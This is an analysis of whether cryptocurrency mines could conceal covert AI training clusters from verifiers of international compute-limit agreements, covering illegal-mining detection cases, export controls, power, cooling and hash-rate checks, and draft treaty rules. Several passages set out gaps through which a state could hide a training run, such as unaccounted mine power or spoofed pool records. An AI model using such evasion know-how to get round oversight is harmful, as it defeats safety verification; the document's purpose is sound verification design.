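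Kazakhstan's illegal mines were larger, and their effect on the grid exposed them. Many miners arrived after China's ban, and Cambridge estimated that the country's hash rate peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Electricity demand grew by about 8% that year, compared with the usual 1 or 2%, and outages followed. The energy ministry estimated that unlicensed miners were drawing up to 1,200 MW, twice as much as licensed ones.

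By March 2022 Kazakhstan's financial monitoring agency had closed 106 illegal mines and seized some 67,000 machines. At a little over 3 kW each, the machines would have drawn about 200 MW in total, or 2 to 4 MW per site, depending on how many sites had machines to seize. Most of the mines may have run for less than a year. The agency linked several to powerful people, including a brother of the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev. The closures came weeks after unrest that had weakened the Nazarbayev family's hold on the country. Officials could hardly have missed megawatt mines on their own network, but owners with political protection had little to fear until the family lost influence.

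Russia allows mining in most regions, so the police mainly pursue people who steal power or mine where regional rules forbid it. In a 2025 raid in St Petersburg, police seized more than 2,700 machines, according to a report listed by Miner Weekly. That many would draw 8 or 9 MW. In July 2025, inspectors checking a power line in Buryatia, in Siberia, found 95 machines running inside a truck, drawing about 300 kW through their own transformer connected to the line.

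### From hidden mines to a hidden AI cluster

Illegal miners had to hide from the local utility and the police, who were best placed to find them. A government hiding its own program does not need to steal electricity, so a utility would have no missing power to trace, and the government can stop its own inspectors from asking questions. The methods that found illegal mines in Malaysia and Iran would fail against it unless the agreement gave foreign inspectors access to the same meter data.

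The government would face foreign intelligence agencies instead. These have satellites, intercepted communications and sources inside ministries, and they would care far more about a treaty violation than about a few unlicensed mines. Their record against illegal mining doesn't show how well they would do, because they had little reason to look for it. Bhutan's case suggests that even reporters can find a state program through its lenders and customs records. An AI program would also need skilled engineers, any of whom could reveal it, and informers abroad can earn much more than $20.

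Covert training would also differ from illegal mining in size and layout. Mining machines work independently, so Malaysia's miners could divide 200 MW among thousands of shops and houses without losing output. One Malaysian site with 24 machines drew about 84 kW, enough for 60 H100s. Thousands of such sites training a model together would lose efficiency because of slow internet links. A program aiming for 10^27 FLOP within a year would therefore want its 150 MW, more than 15 times the load seized in St Petersburg, at one site or a few. Xinjiang's illegal mines are the only ones covered here that might have approached that size, but their size is not public.

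At the low limit, a cheater would need a thousand H100s for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and these would draw less power than the average illegal mine in Kazakhstan. They could fit in one building, so the cheater would not have to spread them across several sites.

How long a site stays hidden matters as much as its size. Analysts noticed China's hidden mining within a few months but could not confirm its location for four years. Bhutan's program ran for about four years before the press reported it, and Kazakhstan's mines ran for months while the grid was visibly failing. The 39-day run on a thousand H100s would end before any of these discoveries. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than a year of site conversion and another year of training, but even that might finish before verifiers found it if they worked no faster than the people who found these mines. Dedicated inspectors should be faster,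 though there is no record yet of how much.

The mines that authorities found are also a biased sample, since nobody can count the ones they missed. For Bitcoin, pool data and the total hash rate partly correct this bias by showing that more mining exists than authorities have found. For AI computing, only a good count of chips could reveal a similar gap.

### Which mining countries could get the chips

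Very few mines outside North America have switched to AI. Only about 10% of the firms in Cambridge's second survey used any of their power for AI or similar computing. Wu attributes the American lead partly to access to capital markets, GPU supply and regulation. A covert program could do without capital markets but would still need GPUs.

Export controls on advanced AI chips vary among the mining countries. In October 2023 the US government extended its license requirement for these chips to more than 40 other countries, including Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and Oman. Russia and Iran already faced much broader embargoes. The extension did not cover Canada, Norway, Paraguay or Indonesia. Canada and Norway are close American allies and face few obstacles to buying the chips.

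Among the states that back mining, the United Arab Emirates has the best prospects for covert AI training. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to the Abu Dhabi company G42. These have the nominal performance of about 75,000 H100s, which at 30% utilization would take 17 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. But a verifier would know about these chips, since the license carries security and reporting conditions. The Emirates could use them to break an agreement only by diverting them from a declared site.

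Russia, Iran and Venezuela would have to buy AI chips through intermediaries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. China has far more money and closer links to chip traders than the other three. Still, a thousand H100s is a tenth of the lowest estimate, and any of these governments could afford them, as could Ethiopia or Bhutan. Export controls that keep out 99% of the chips a country wants may not prevent a training run on that many chips.

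Reaching the high limit of 10^27 FLOP in a year takes roughly 100,000 H100s, at a cost of more than $3 billion, plus replacements for those that fail. Iran and Venezuela could hardly obtain that many in secret, and the price alone would probably rule it out for Ethiopia. Russia has ample mining sites but no factory that could make modern AI chips, so it would need a smuggling operation nearly as large as the one estimated for China.

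China has the mining sites and the AI chips for a covert training run. In mid-2026, its illegal mines were still using enough electricity to run about 1.6 million H100s. Diverting 5% of the AI chips sold in China since 2022 would be enough for the 10^27 FLOP run. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, but the mines have much more power than the run would need.

Cryptocurrency mines in the United States draw about three times as much power as China's, and American companies own most of the world's AI chips. The EIA could not establish the capacity of a quarter of the U.S. mines it had found. Export controls don't restrict an American program, so a verifier who ranked countries for inspection by how easily they can buy chips would have to put the United States first.

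## Could an AI cluster pass for a mine?

A verifier who knows where a mine is may still not know what it contains. A Bitcoin mine and an AI cluster of the same size both draw power day and night through their own substations and turn nearly all of it into heat. They differ in their cooling, wiring, staff and data traffic. A verifier can see some of these differences in satellite images, but can find others only in the records of utilities, suppliers and mining pools, or by inspecting the site.

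| Sign | Typical Bitcoin mine | AI training cluster | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over a day | Steady, often with drops when power is expensive | Steady for months | Utility |
| Power over seconds | Almost constant | Jumps and drops many times a minute | A fast meter on the site's line |
| Cooling | Wall fans, or outdoor coolers for water-cooled machines | Chillers, cooling towers or outdoor coolers | Satellites |
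| Backup generators | Usually none | Rows of them at most commercial sites | Satellites |
| Buildings | Sheds or containers | Large sealed halls | Satellites |
| Heat | About equal to the power drawn | The same | Thermal satellites |
| Outside network traffic | Tiny but constant, to a pool | Small, if training stays at one site | Internet provider, intelligence agencies |
| Deliveries | Thousands of identical small machines | GPU servers, fast switches, optical cable | Customs, suppliers |
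| Staff | A few technicians | Network, cooling and software engineers | Hiring records, informers |

### Electricity

How much power a site draws does little to narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which probably leaves out many corporate and Chinese ones. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospital campuses also draw that much around the clock. At 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of ordinary American businesses draw similar amounts.

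The timing of the load is more useful. A mine that pays hourly electricity prices should stop whenever hashing earns less than the power costs. An Antminer S23 Hyd that earns $16.72 a day from 132 kilowatt-hours breaks even at about 12.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a machine of average efficiency at about 6 cents. Some grid operators also pay large customers to stop when power is short. Riot Platforms reported $31.7 million in power credits for August 2023, when it mined 333 bitcoin worth about $9 million.

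AI chips cost too much to switch off as readily as mining machines. An H100 bought for $31,000 and used for four years costs about 88 cents an hour before electricity. It draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the site's other power use, so leaving it idle wastes about 63 cents of the purchase price for every kilowatt-hour saved. That is five to ten times the miner's break-even electricity price.

A verifier with hourly meter readings could therefore check whether a supposed mine's load falls when power is expensive. A load that never falls at a site paying hourly prices would justify a visit. A falling load is weaker evidence of mining, because a training run could also pause every day and finish perhaps a fifth later. Many real mines also buy hydropower at a fixed price, so they have no reason to stop when market prices rise.

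Measurements taken every second could also catch the rapid swings in an AI cluster's load, unless batteries smooth them. A billing meter that averages over 15 minutes would miss them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to classify chips' work from outside measurements such as power use if a well-resourced state tried to defeat the test. They were considering known AI data centers, where the verifier must tell training from other AI work. Telling GPUs from mining ASICs should be easier, but there seems to be no published trial of this.

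### Cooling and buildings

Epoch AI's *Data Centers* is a public database of the largest sites that run chips specialized for AI, so it excludes Bitcoin mines. In satellite images, Epoch AI looks for cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories.

Like an AI data center, a mine has a substation, but it usually lacks backup generators. A site without generators could still be an AI cluster, because the largest AI sites increasingly install too little backup power to cover their peak load, and a site built only for training needs even less. Older mines cool their machines by blowing outdoor air through the building, while water-cooled mines have rows of outdoor coolers with fans on top, much like those of a liquid-cooled AI hall. Chillers are more suspicious because mining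 machines tolerate much hotter air than GPU servers do. If a mine in a hot region adds chillers, its operator should have to explain them.

Epoch AI also estimates a site's power from its cooling units. Its analysts count the units and their fans, then work out how much heat each can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products:

computing power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

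The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI's model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were 77 to 118% of it, though the analysts had tuned the model partly on those cases. Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. The analysts once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

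For a mine, this method would give a rough estimate of the site's total power. That estimate can be used to check the owner's meter readings, but not to tell hashing from training. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard data center buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips.

Thermal images have a similar limit. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, published a satellite image of a large Bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-meter resolution, and said it showed activity inside the site in near-real time. If that claim holds up, such images could show that a mine declared closed by its owner was still running, but not what was running there.

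Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing power in November 2026, with a range of 30 to 78%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* puts the database's coverage a year earlier at 15%. Epoch's analysts find most sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and they acknowledge that the database is missing many sites below 100 MW. A covert program would announce nothing, and a training run of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would need far less than 100 MW.

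Satellites are better at following construction than at finding sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. In one of its examples, a press release from Khazna, which was building a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearly complete only in August. The study also describes photographs taken from an aircraft that showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis, which had permits for 15.

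A verifier with archived images of every known mine could look for the same kind of change. Conversion is probably the best time to catch an AI cluster at a mine, because new halls, chillers and generators have to be delivered and installed. Some conversions are easier to see than others. IREN's liquid-cooled halls at Childress were new buildings, visible from the time the foundations were laid, whereas its air-cooled servers in British Columbia went into existing mining halls and would have changed the view from above much less.

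### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW limit for satellite detection comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which uses satellite images to identify data centers. It detected every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

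Four sites is a very small sample, since a program that can find half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not state how many larger sites the sample contained, or how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers. They acknowledge that the limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

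The better argument for a limit near 10 MW is that large cooling towers and water-cooled chiller plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square meters, so a row of large towers would look out of place beside it. A cluster of 1,000 needs only the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

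This argument is much weaker for a mine, which is also a modest building that gives off megawatts of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten do not mention any mines in Clymer's sample, so the results don't show whether his program can tell a mine from an AI data center. If it can't, a verifier would need another way to clear each of the 137 mining sites the US government had identified by early 2024.

The 10 MW limit also holds only if nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. At 30% utilization, 10,000 H100s would do 10^25 FLOP in 39 days, and 100,000 would do 10^27 in about 13 months. The largest cluster they think might stay hidden could therefore just reach the highest of the proposed limits.

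*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a state would be more likely to hide a cluster underground or disguise it as ordinary industry than to put it on the seabed. Power and cooling for 100,000 H100s look feasible under water, but training on that scale needs constant repairs by hand, such as reseating the plugs of optical cables. Nobody can reach the machines to do this on the seabed, whereas a mine on land has no such problem. The paper did not test how well a disguise on land would work, so its ranking mostly reflects how difficult the seabed is.

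### Traffic, deliveries and staff

A mine's network connection carries little data, and a training cluster's may not carry much more, because the heavy traffic of training stays on the network inside the hall. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the outside traffic (downloads of text and software, and copies of the model) a weak signal that an operator can eliminate. However, the methods that make training across several sites practical need 100 megabits per second or more, sustained for weeks, which a mine has no use for. A real mine also exchanges small messages with its pool all day, so a site that claims to mine but never contacts a pool is suspicious.

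Baker and colleagues suggest using the public statements and private records of data center suppliers, since an AI site contains many specialized components besides the chips. A Bitcoin mine has no use for high-speed network switches or thousands of fiber cables. A supplier's invoice for such equipment, addressed to a mine, would be better evidence of an AI cluster than most satellite images.

*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes combining data such as building permits, electricity data, job advertisements, satellite images and water use, much as banks combine records to detect money laundering. Most of the sources it lists are American public databases, so the system would work best in the United States, which already publishes the most about its mines, and worst in a secretive state.

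Some of the engineers who run a large AI cluster may disclose it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, citing their strong record in other fields. These methods work less well on small sites because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, a small facility employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that cars in the parking lot show only that staff are probably present, so they are little help.

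An inspector inside the hall could quickly tell a mine from an AI cluster. A mine has thousands of small machines on shelves, each with one thin network cable, while an AI cluster has racks of GPU servers joined by bundles of optical fiber. Baker and colleagues recommend checking declared AI data centers for hidden rooms containing undeclared chips, and a mine would need the same check. A thousand H100s fill only about 63 racks even when the operator spaces them out, so they would fit in a small corner of a large mine.

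### Comparing hash rate with electricity

A mine produces valid hashes, which an AI cluster cannot, and a pool pays for them. A verifier could compare the amount of hashing in the pool's records with the electricity the site used. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies of eight proposals into categories, and none of these covers this comparison, although they include power monitoring and financial intelligence separately. The check is therefore an inference from how mining works, and is apparently untested.

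A 100 MW site full of S23 Hyd miners should deliver about 10.5 EH/s, which would earn about five bitcoin a day at the network's size in the third quarter of 2026. If the pool's records show 5 EH/s, mining accounts for only 48 MW. The other 52 MW could run about 37,000 H100s, which would do 10^25 FLOP in under two weeks. The GPUs could not make up the missing hash rate, because they are thousands of times slower than ASICs at Bitcoin's hash function.

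The verifier must know which machines the mine has. Machines across the network average about 20 MW per EH/s, so a verifier who assumed average equipment would consider 5 EH/s from 100 MW normal. Identifying the machines requires an inventory by model, confirmed by sales records or a visit.

Even with a good inventory, some power will be hard to account for. Machines run hotter or slower than their ratings, and fans, pumps and transformers use electricity too. If the verifier can account for 95% of the power at a 100 MW mine, the remaining 5 MW could power about 3,600 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 11 days. The comparison works much better for a limit of 10^27 FLOP, since a run of that size needs far more power than the comparison would miss.

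The pool operator might also be dishonest. AntPool, one of the largest pools, began as part of Bitmain, and a Chinese covert program might be able to influence it. But most pools mark the blocks they win, so anyone can count them. A pool with a fifth of the network should win about 860 blocks a month, give or take 26. If it credited one member with 10.5 EH/s that did not exist, it would claim about 48 more blocks a month than it won. That could pass for bad luck in a single month but would be hard to explain after three. A site that mined without a pool would leave its own, noisier record of about 48 blocks a month, give or take seven.

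The most serious weakness is that a hash doesn't show where it was computed. Pools see internet addresses, which misled Cambridge's researchers about the location of Chinese mining, so a pool account doesn't prove that the hashing happened at the site in question. An inspector could test this by asking the owner to switch off one hall for half an hour and checking whether the meter reading and the pool's figures fall together. An inspector already on site could also look inside, so comparing the meter with the pool's figures would be most useful as a continuous check between visits.

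Mines that run on graphics cards need closer monitoring than mines that run on ASICs. ASICs cannot be used for training, so proof that they are hashing is enough to explain their power use. Graphics cards can switch between hashing and training within a day, so the verifier would have to track their hash rate hour by hour.

### Mines as security threats

The US government has treated a mine as a security risk, though for reasons unrelated to AI training. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a company ultimately majority-owned by Chinese nationals, to sell a mine in Cheyenne, Wyoming. The mine was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which houses nuclear missiles, according to the US Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne Cloud Computing* (2024). The government objected to the location and to foreign-made equipment "potentially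 capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities". The Treasury did not claim that anyone had used the machines to spy.

MineOne bought the land in June 2022 without notifying the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the federal group that reviews such purchases. The committee's staff investigated after a tip from the public. The order came almost two years after the purchase, even though the site was next to a missile base and the United States has an office dedicated to unreported deals. The ownership was not obvious either, since the order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (2024), identifies the parent as a company registered in the British Virgin Islands.

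The committee could have let MineOne stay under agreed conditions, but concluded that no agreement would be effective, verifiable and possible to monitor. MineOne had to remove its equipment and, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024), sell within 120 days under close government supervision. The government tolerates less risk beside a missile base than an arms inspector might, but it also had far more legal power over the site than a verifier would have abroad.

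Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the Department of Homeland Security had led an investigation into whether someone could control Bitmain's mining machines remotely to spy or to disrupt the American power grid. Bitmain denied that it could control them from China. In 2017, programmers had found a feature in the firmware of Bitmain's Antminer machines, nicknamed Antbleed, that regularly contacted a Bitmain server and would have let the company stop a customer's machine. Bitmain said it had meant the feature for owners whose machines were stolen, and removed it.

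American mines draw about 7 GW, so switching off a large share of them at once could disturb the grid, but that would not turn mining machines into AI hardware. Inspecting imports would be more relevant to AI verification. Customs officers could open a sample of machines from any shipment labeled as mining equipment and see whether the boards carry hash chips or something else.

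## How do proposed AI agreements treat mining hardware and sites?

The published proposals set out which chips an agreement covers and which sites owners must declare, but they do so for data centers full of AI chips, so readers have to infer how the rules would apply to a mine. An inspector who opens a machine at a mine can see whether it holds hash chips or GPUs, but those rules determine what the inspector can do about it.

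### Which chips the definitions cover

Scher and colleagues give the most exact definitions, because they wrote their proposal as a draft treaty. They define AI chips as chips designed primarily for AI, including GPUs. The term may also cover hardware designed for other purposes that an owner can "effectively" repurpose for AI. They leave a more precise definition to a future annex and concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips.

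The proposed agreements therefore rely mainly on total computing speed and memory. A set of chips becomes a "covered chip cluster" when its combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which is 15,824 TFLOP/s in FP16 or 1,280 GB. Chips count as one set if they are in one place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together over a network. Owners would have to keep every covered cluster in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.

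For old graphics cards, the memory limit is much stricter than the speed limit. Nvidia lists the RTX 3090's tensor-core speed as 71 TFLOP/s, or twice that if running sums are also kept in only 16 bits, so exceeding the speed limit takes roughly 110 to 220 cards. Each card has 24 GB of memory, so 54 are enough to exceed the memory limit. These cards would fill nine six-card rigs and draw about 19 kW, which a garage could supply. Their combined peak speed would equal that of four to eight H100s.

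Scher and colleagues included memory in their limit to stop people from spreading a forbidden training run over many small groups of chips. They did not intend the limit to catch hobbyists, and say nobody would cross it by accident with a few old game consoles. But an internet café with 161 gaming PCs, each with an 8 GB card, would cross it if gaming cards count as AI chips.

Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card is harder to classify because there are three different figures for its speed. It does 50 TFLOP/s on paper and about 6.3 in PyTorch, but would do roughly 200, two thirds of an A100's speed, if its tensor cores worked. An owner would therefore need about 320, 2,500 or 80 cards, respectively, to exceed the speed limit. The memory limit applies at 161 cards, which in PyTorch do about as much work as a single H100. Negotiators would have to decide whether to rate the card as sold or by what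 its chip could do without Nvidia's restrictions. The second option would guard against an owner who found a way around those restrictions.

A Bitcoin ASIC does zero FLOP/s and has no memory for a model, so no number of them would count as a covered cluster. The draft still classes it as an "advanced computer chip," a category that includes every chip made on a 28-nanometer process or finer. Parties could sell such chips to countries outside the agreement only with authorization and tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find export controls on non-AI chips only in this one. The rule would create a record of mining machines shipped to non-members, which could help a verifier check what a mine there contains. Sales between members would be unrestricted and leave no such record.

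Scher and Thiergart would exclude facilities whose chips cannot support a large training run. They expect verifiers to do this as US export controls do, by classifying certain chips as AI chips and ignoring the rest. The October 2023 version of those controls scored a chip by multiplying its speed in TFLOP/s by the number of bits in each number, which gives 15,824 for an H100 and at most about 2,300 for an RTX 3090. The RTX 3090 was exempt because the rules did not cover chips that scored below 4,800 and were not designed or marketed for data centers. The CMP 170HX scores about 800 at its listed speed, too low for the rules to apply even if it were sold for data centers. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia released a month after the Merge ended Ethereum mining, scores about 5,300 and needed an export license. A verifier who used this list would ignore nearly all the gaming cards that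 Ethereum miners used.

Baker and colleagues aim to verify only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. They avoid a much lower threshold because checking consumer hardware could be impractically intrusive. They count chips in many places as one cluster if a single entity controls them. A program with 150,000 former mining cards would have the theoretical speed of about 3,000 H100s and would meet that threshold. But they task verifiers with finding hidden data centers and scattered collections of "AI chips", which leaves open whether gaming cards count.

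One of Koopmanschap and Barten's more optimistic conclusions is that inspectors could keep control of chips in monitored facilities even under a very low compute threshold. That conclusion depends partly on their decision to cover only AI accelerators, leaving out older and general-purpose chips, which lack built-in security features. External monitoring devices might make up for that, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such devices would work in every case.

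| Proposal | RTX 3090 | CMP 170HX | Bitcoin ASIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Covered in groups of 54 or more, if gaming cards count | Covered in groups of 161 or more, if mining cards count | Never part of a covered cluster, but exports to non-members need approval |
| Scher and Thiergart | Excluded, if the list follows US export rules | Excluded at its paper speed | Excluded |
| Baker and colleagues | Unclear, and only in collections that match thousands of high-end chips | The same | Excluded |
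| Koopmanschap and Barten | Left to later research | Not an AI accelerator as sold | Not an AI accelerator |

### Whether to count the old cards

Between 10 and 13 million graphics cards from Ethereum mining probably survive. They are the same products as the cards in gamers' PCs, so inspectors could not register them without also registering tens of millions of other gaming cards of the same age. The world's 20 million AI chips would be a minority on such a register.

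The argument for counting them is that a large collection could exceed the agreement's training limits. The program with 150,000 cards could pass 10^24 FLOP in about six weeks. Scher and colleagues also propose banning further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. If the program could split one of these models across its cards, it would reach the lower limit in about four days.

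Better algorithms make the same cards more useful every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would produce a model that takes 2.7×10^25 FLOP today. They warn that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They propose restricting research, including work on training outside monitored facilities and possibly on consumer hardware that trains efficiently. That could slow the development of new methods, but it could not withdraw those already published, such as DiLoCo.

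The same authors doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. The old cards also lack the hardware for remote monitoring. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, but this requires new chips or a second processor beside each old one. Firmware updates could add a weaker form of tracking, but owners could decline them.

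Even if a state tried to register every old mining card, verifiers would have no reliable total to check its count against. Verifiers can audit AI chips because a few companies know how many they made and, in most cases, who bought them. Nobody recorded how many mining cards were scrapped. If a state registered two million cards and a verifier expected three million, the missing million might have been thrown away, so the verifier could not accuse the state of hiding them.

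A compromise is to ignore single cards and count collections, as the draft treaty does for AI chips. It would let owners keep small numbers of chips at home as long as they did not combine them into a covered cluster or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch for sales of more than one H100-equivalent. A single RTX 3090 is far below that threshold, but an order for 14 would exceed it. The draft also envisages governments buying up chips. At $200 each, 12 million mining cards would cost $2.4 billion, though many gamers would spend the money on faster replacements. A government would spend its money better by buying the stock of former mining companies, whose cards are already together.

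Counting collections of cards rather than single cards seems the better choice, since one old card would take centuries to reach the compute limit in any of the proposed bans. Its weakness is that it relies on each government to police its own territory. That works when the buyer is private, but a government assembling the cards itself would not report them, so the verifier would have to depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. This gap matters for a limit of 10^24 FLOP and hardly at all for one of 10^27.

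### Whether to make mines declare themselves

In Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, whether a site must be declared depends on the chips in it, so a Bitcoin mine without AI chips would not have to be declared, however much power it draws. Only its electricity use would attract attention. They propose that inspectors visit sites with unusually high power draw, such as aluminum smelters and desalination plants, to make sure that nobody has secretly turned them into data centers. Large mines also draw unusually high power.

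Under the draft, a member can request such a visit, called a challenge inspection, if it has credible information about forbidden activity. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. But each country could receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year. At that rate, inspecting the 137 American mines that the US government had identified by early 2024 would take nearly seven years, even if inspectors visited nothing else there.

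A challenge inspection also needs the consent of every member of the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own mines, and the two countries host about half of the world's Bitcoin mining. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.

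Requiring owners to declare every mine above a certain size would avoid some of these problems. Owners would state the site's location, power draw and machines, and accept routine visits. An inventory of machines would also let a verifier compare a mine's hash rate with its electricity use between visits. More importantly, an undeclared mine would be a violation in itself, so a verifier who found one would not have to prove that it contained AI chips. Other agreements work this way. According to Scher and colleagues, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 former production plants, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

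Baker and colleagues consider accounting for electricity instead of AI chips, but prefer chips because electricity has many uses. Koopmanschap and Barten list refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and factories that run around the clock among the customers whose steady loads resemble a data center's. If an agreement covered only mines, a state could put its cluster in another kind of building. Covering every large steady load would require inspectors to visit paper mills and hospitals. Some governments would also have trouble declaring mines. China, for example, would have to list operations that it bans but its officials partly tolerate.

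A declaration rule is still worth having for a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because a run of that size needs about 150 MW for a year and few mines are that large. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the rule would have to cover the far more numerous sites of about 1 MW, and the owner of a real mine could still set aside one corner for GPUs. Members of the draft treaty would aim not to keep AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers. This would make mixed sites less common, such as mines with ASICs in one hall and GPUs in the next. The 1991 START I treaty kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites for a similar reason.

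### The American survey of 2024

The closest precedent for compulsory declarations is a survey by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) that lasted about a month. In late January 2024 the agency ordered mining companies to report their electricity use. The order covered 82 companies, according to *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024). The Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group, said the survey was meant to fill a data gap and help grid operators plan for new loads. The Office of Management and Budget, which must approve federal surveys, let the EIA use an emergency procedure that skips the usual steps.

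Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, sued on 22 February. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) reports that they accused the government of "contrived and self-inflicted urgency" and invasive data collection. Gray Reed, a law firm that represented them, argues that the EIA never showed, as the law requires, that skipping the normal process would prevent public harm.

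The miners won a 14-day delay of the deadline, and on 1 March the government settled and withdrew the survey, according to Fortune's *Department of Energy drops emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after legal backlash* (2024). It also agreed to destroy the answers it had already collected. The council's president, Lee Bratcher, objected that the government had demanded sensitive business information under threat of criminal penalties and had promised to publish it, according to Disruption Banking's *The U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration Agree to Discontinue* (2024).

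The settlement does not bar the US government from surveying mines. The lawsuit challenged the emergency procedure used for the survey, and the case ended before a court could rule on a survey adopted in the normal way. A treaty would have firmer legal support if Congress passed a law to carry it out, as it did in 1998 to make private companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Confidential declarations would also answer Bratcher's complaint about publication. But the case shows how a country that had signed an agreement in good faith could fail to deliver its declarations on time, since the government had given up the data eight days after two plaintiffs went to court.

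Texas and Russia require some cryptocurrency miners to register, but neither government designed its register to show which chips a site contains. In November 2024 the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted a rule requiring mines that draw more than 75 MW from the state's main grid to register every year and report their location, owners and electricity demand. Russia has required mining companies to join a tax-service register since November 2024, but exempts individuals who use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, enough for about two machines. The Texas threshold is too high for most of the proposed limits, because a site just below it could run about 50,000 H100s, which would do 10^25 FLOP in a week.

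### Tracking chips instead of sites

Mines converted for AI are filled with new chips, so a verifier who tracks the chips will learn about the conversion without watching the mine. Under the draft treaty, tracking would begin at the factory and continue through testing, packaging and sale until the chip was installed in a declared facility. Member states would give 14 days' notice of any transfer and update their registers every 90 days. IREN's plan for 140,000 GPUs would appear in those records as soon as the first shipment was due. If a shipment disappeared on the way to a secret site, the verifier would at least know how many chips were missing.

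Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking both chips and data centers but expect chip tracking to be more reliable, because few companies make the chips and covert data centers may be hard to find. Chips are also closer to the activity that the agreement limits. Methods for training across several sites let many small data centers do the work of a large one, so a list of large sites would miss them. Most other authors put a similar emphasis on chips. Of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, seven include a register of chip locations and five include monitoring of power use.

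Chip tracking works less well for AI chips that buyers obtained before it began. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not tie to a particular company, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and the other 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A state could fill a mine with chips like these without creating any new record. Site declarations and inspections would be most useful for such chips, because the verifier would have no shipment to follow. If tracking of new chips worked, verifiers would in principle need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

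Tracking new chips does not cover former mining cards. Miners bought most of them between 2017 and 2022, often through ordinary shops, and many have changed hands since. Scher and colleagues would ask chip makers and distributors for sales records from "the previous few years". Those records would miss many of these cards and rarely show who now owns the rest. The proposed rule that a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction would not help either, because it applies only to chips already on record.

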